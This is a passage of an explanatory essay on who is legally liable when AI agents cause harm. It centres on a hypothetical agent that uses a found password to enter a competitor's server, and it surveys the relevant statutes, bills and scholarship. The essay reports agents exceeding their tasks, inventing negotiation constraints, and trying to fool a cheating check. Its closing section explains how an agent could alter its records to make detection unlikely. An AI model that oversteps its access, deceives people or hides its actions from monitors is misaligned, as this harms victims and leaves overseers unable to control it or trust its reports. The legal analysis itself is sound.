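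**An employer's liability for staff** would help the competitor most. If the analyst had given the task to a junior colleague who then used the stolen password, the retailer might have to pay even if it had trained and supervised him carefully. Courts can hold an employer liable for methods it prohibited, provided the employee was still trying to do the job. But the rule applies to human staff, and the Restatement treats a program as an instrument.

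This treatment can both hurt and help companies. Dickinson Wright thinks it hurts them because the retailer can't say its software acted on its own, and the retailer may indeed be unable to deny responsibility for the login. But the competitor would still have to prove carelessness, which it wouldn't have to do if an employee had committed the wrong.

Gervais and Nay would apply the employer's rule to agents by looking at how broad the instructions were. A retailer that told its agent to collect public prices has a good argument that the login was outside the assignment. That argument would be much weaker if the retailer had told the agent to "find out what they charge." Their approach seems fair, since a company that gains from giving an agent wide discretion should also bear more of the risk. A Canadian tribunal reached a related result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), when it held the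 airline responsible for a wrong answer from its chatbot.

### Three new rules

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) describes this as a rule for civil defendants, so it wouldn't affect a prosecution.

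If the competitor sued in California, AB 316 would prevent the retailer and the developer from defending themselves by saying only that the agent acted alone. The competitor would still have to prove its claim, and the defendants could argue that they couldn't have foreseen the login. Evidence of how independently the agent behaved might support that argument.

The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, also lets the retailer and the developer argue that someone else was partly at fault. If the competitor won a negligence claim, a jury might still assign it 30% of the fault for leaving the password in public, and it would recover $14,000 of its $20,000 loss. The retailer and the developer could also blame each other, although their contract may decide which of them finally pays.

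President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mentions "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose. It changes prosecutors' priorities but not what they have to prove. The analyst did employ an agent, but to read public pages.

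The retailer's next actions could matter more. If a manager learns where the price list came from and then uses the secret discounts to undercut the competitor, the manager is acting knowingly. The competitor might have a claim for misuse of trade secrets, even if nobody is criminally liable for the original login.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defect even if nobody proves they were careless. A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can presume some of this if the manufacturer withholds evidence or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

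The competitor could not claim under the directive if the same events happened in Europe, because only human beings can. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not property or data that people use only for professional purposes. A customer might have a claim if the agent had erased the living-room plans she had saved on the server. The competitor would have to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

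### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to provide reasonable safeguards for an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop hacking offences by operators and developers.

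| Party | Under current hacking law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst | Not guilty, because she didn't intend the login | Possibly liable if she counts as an operator and was reckless |
| The retailer | Not guilty, unless an employee intended it | Liable if it knowingly ran the agent and the necessary recklessness is present |
| The developer | Not guilty | Liable if it had reason to know the agent could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards |
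| The agent | Not a person | No change |

If the phrase about operators means that the agent has to be reckless, courts would face the same question about a machine's mind that Tokson thinks they aren't ready for. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* suggests a more workable meaning, since Hawley said he wanted to make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, the retailer would be liable if it had seen the agent use found passwords before and let it continue, but probably not for a first, unexpected login.

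The rule for developers is stricter. Large developers test their models' hacking skills, so they would almost always know that an agent could hack, and a trial would focus on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A developer couldn't protect itself by not testing, because having reason to know would be enough. But the developer in the example might have known that its agent could hack without seeing any sign that it tended to do so unasked. Murphy says that heads of AI companies should face prison, but "reason to know" is close to negligence, which is normally too little for a prison sentence.

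RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the bill to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to escape. The comparison fits the hackers who used Claude Code in 2025, because they chose to commit a crime, but it doesn't fit the password case, where the agent acted on its own.

RedState also argues that heavy penalties would slow American companies in their competition with China. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasised that competition at Hawley's hearing. President Trump has repeatedly opposed more regulation. This drawback is real, but its size depends on how courts interpret "reasonable safeguards", and developers already say they want safeguards. Bailey raised a more technical objection, telling Johnson that hacking laws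 are supposed to be neutral about technology. He is unsure that changing the Act would help.

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the bill had been introduced. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if it passed. The bill will expire if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and RedState thinks it is unlikely to pass by then.

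Two other bills focus on lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026) first reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The competitor is such a third party because it has no contract with the retailer or the developer.

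### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), arguing that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control its behaviour well enough. A machine that learns may act in ways its maker and operator cannot predict, and Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them for those actions. Today's models usually stop learning after training, but the argument still applies because neither the developer nor the retailer could list everything the price-collecting agent might do.

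*AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor, 2020) applies criminal law to the problem, using the Random Darknet Shopper as a case study. *'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) focuses on cases where an AI system does something that would be a crime for a human, but nobody can fairly punish a person or the system. Its example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent it. The password case fits this category if the analyst, the retailer and the developer all took proper care.

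Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never required direct access to a mind. Courts infer intent from behaviour, attribute it to companies, which have no minds, and enforce contracts that people later say they signed as a joke. Gervais and Nay would therefore still not treat AI systems as legal persons, and would attribute what the systems do to the people and companies behind them. In criminal law, they focus mainly on recklessness, and therefore on the decision to deploy the agent.

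Their reply works better in some versions of the example than in others:

- **The first time.** The retailer tested the agent, limited its access and had no warning. Nobody was reckless, so existing criminal law attributes the login to no one.
- **A known habit.** The agent used a found password last month, and the retailer changed nothing. The retailer was arguably reckless, but the hacking statute requires intentional access, so it may still escape conviction.
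- **Avoided reports.** A manager strongly suspected that the agent was breaking in and gave orders not to show him its records. Wilful blindness may supply the missing knowledge.

Only the first version is a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. In the second, someone is plainly to blame, but the statute doesn't cover their conduct. Congress could fix this by making reckless deployment an offence, roughly as Hawley and Murphy propose for operators. Gervais and Nay also suggest endangerment offences, which would punish someone for creating a serious risk before any harm occurred. They concede that criminal law is the hardest area for their approach and should remain a last resort.

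They try to show that companies can no longer plead ignorance. In one experiment, AI agents negotiated contracts in 100 sessions and made up budget limits and costs that weren't in their instructions. This is useful evidence that agents will mislead people without being told to, though the experiment was artificial, and Claude Code ran it and did the first evaluation. Inventing a budget limit is also common bargaining behaviour. The incidents of summer 2026 give the retailer a much better reason to expect an agent to misuse a password.

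Even in the first version of the case, no one may need to be held criminally responsible. People often suffer losses from accidents for which no one deserves punishment. The competitor's immediate problem is the $20,000, and the law can provide compensation without finding anyone guilty.

### Strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants developers of the most advanced AI to pay for the harm their systems cause, no matter how careful the developers were. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) explains that Weil compares developing such systems to keeping wild animals, whose owners already face strict liability. Krook also proposes strict liability for developers, but only for large-scale harm. Under Weil's rule, the competitor wouldn't have to find out which precaution the developer had neglected. This would help considerably,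 because most of the evidence is on the developer's computers.

Strict liability could also encourage precautions that courts don't know about. Suppose an approval step for unfamiliar logins would cost a developer $500,000 a year and prevent 100 intrusions that cost victims $20,000 each. Without the step, a strictly liable developer would owe victims $2 million, so adding it would be cheaper. Under negligence, the developer would have the same incentive only if victims could show that the step was possible and courts agreed that it was required.

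That calculation assumes that victims notice the intrusion, but two of the three organisations that Anthropic's agents entered had not. If victims discovered only one intrusion in five, the developer's expected bill would fall to $400,000, less than the cost of the approval step. A very large disaster poses a similar problem, since no company could pay for all the damage. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, in smaller cases that show a risk of something much worse. Experts at the event Keith reports on discussed another option, compulsory insurance modelled on the scheme for American nuclear power.

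In the retailer's example, strict liability also gives the retailer less reason to be careful if the developer pays for everything, even though the developer may have no control over which websites the retailer lets the agent visit. A better version would let the developer recover part of the cost from an operator that ignored the developer's instructions.

Slabe supports strict liability for some civil claims but thinks a criminal conviction should require fault. He proposes an offence based on a 2023 British law that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company's AI system caused harm above a certain threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it could prove that it had taken reasonable precautions.

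This avoids the question of what the agent intended and requires the company to produce evidence it already has. But Slabe's offence applies to a company that both developed and deployed the system. It could cover a developer that released its agent to the public, but apparently not the retailer, which only deployed it. The competitor's $20,000 might also be below the threshold.

### Dogs and their owners

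Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compare AI systems to gentler animals than Weil does. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that they borrow from medieval English law on dogs, foxes and wolves to sort AI systems by how risky they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
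|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives business advice | Fox: a freely copied model that gives bad coding advice |
| **Higher risk** | Pit bull: a system that decides which emergency patients go first | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without an owner |

The framework is useful because it separates the problem of getting owners to control their agents (pit bulls) from the problem of agents with no owner to sue (wolves). Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that would identify an agent's owner and permissions. Tags would have helped Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who didn't know who was running the agent that attacked him. They would be less reliable in the password case, because an agent that logs in as a human employee might well do so without its tag.

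Agents are harder to sort by risk than dogs. Before the break-in, the retailer's agent would have looked as harmless as a Pomeranian, because it only read prices. Afterwards it looked as dangerous as a pit bull, though its model and task were the same. Harvard Magazine presents the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but those agents had an owner, OpenAI, which shut them down once it knew what they were doing.

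English and American courts traditionally held the owner of an ordinary dog strictly liable only if the owner knew it was dangerous, often because it had already bitten someone. Kajunju's argument about repeated incidents follows the same logic, but it doesn't settle whether incidents involving one model should count against the next. If they didn't, developers could start again with a clean record every few months, so a fairer rule would also count incidents involving the same developer's earlier models.

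### Punishing the agent itself

Gabriel Hallevy argued in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) that a system could be criminally liable if it met the external and mental elements of an offence, and that courts could adapt punishments, for instance by deleting the system or taking it out of service temporarily. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), an essay by seven researchers, doesn't rule out the idea, noting that the law already regulates dangerous animals and holds corporations liable, though neither is human.

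The comparison with corporations is weaker than it looks. Slabe notes that convicting a company affects shareholders, whose money is at risk, and managers, whose careers are at risk. The price-collecting agent has no money or career. If a court ordered the retailer to delete it, the retailer could set up another copy the same afternoon, as Krook also points out. The retailer or the developer would have to pay any fine, so one of them would be punished instead of the agent.

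In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Abbott and Sarch accept that convicting an AI might express society's condemnation and give developers a reason to prevent such crimes. They conclude that smaller changes to the law on people and companies could achieve most of this with fewer drawbacks. That seems right for the password case, where there are two companies to sue and regulate. Weinstock suggests treating an agent like a corporation when nobody can trace it to a person. Someone would still have to provide the money, perhaps through an industry insurance fund.

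Nerantzi and Sartor propose deterring AI systems without blaming them. An agent that weighs gains against losses might avoid a crime if the expected penalty, the chance of detection times the size of the penalty, exceeds the gain. Suppose training gives the agent 10 points for getting the secret price list and deducts 1,000 points if it is caught using a stolen password. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 50 points, so the agent should not use the password.

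The developer would have to build this penalty into the agent, so it is closer to a safety measure than to a punishment. It could also teach the agent to hide its actions. If the agent could reduce the chance of detection to 0.5% by altering its records, the expected penalty would fall to 5 points, and the break-in would be worth it again. At Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents looked for a way to fool the check they thought would catch them cheating.
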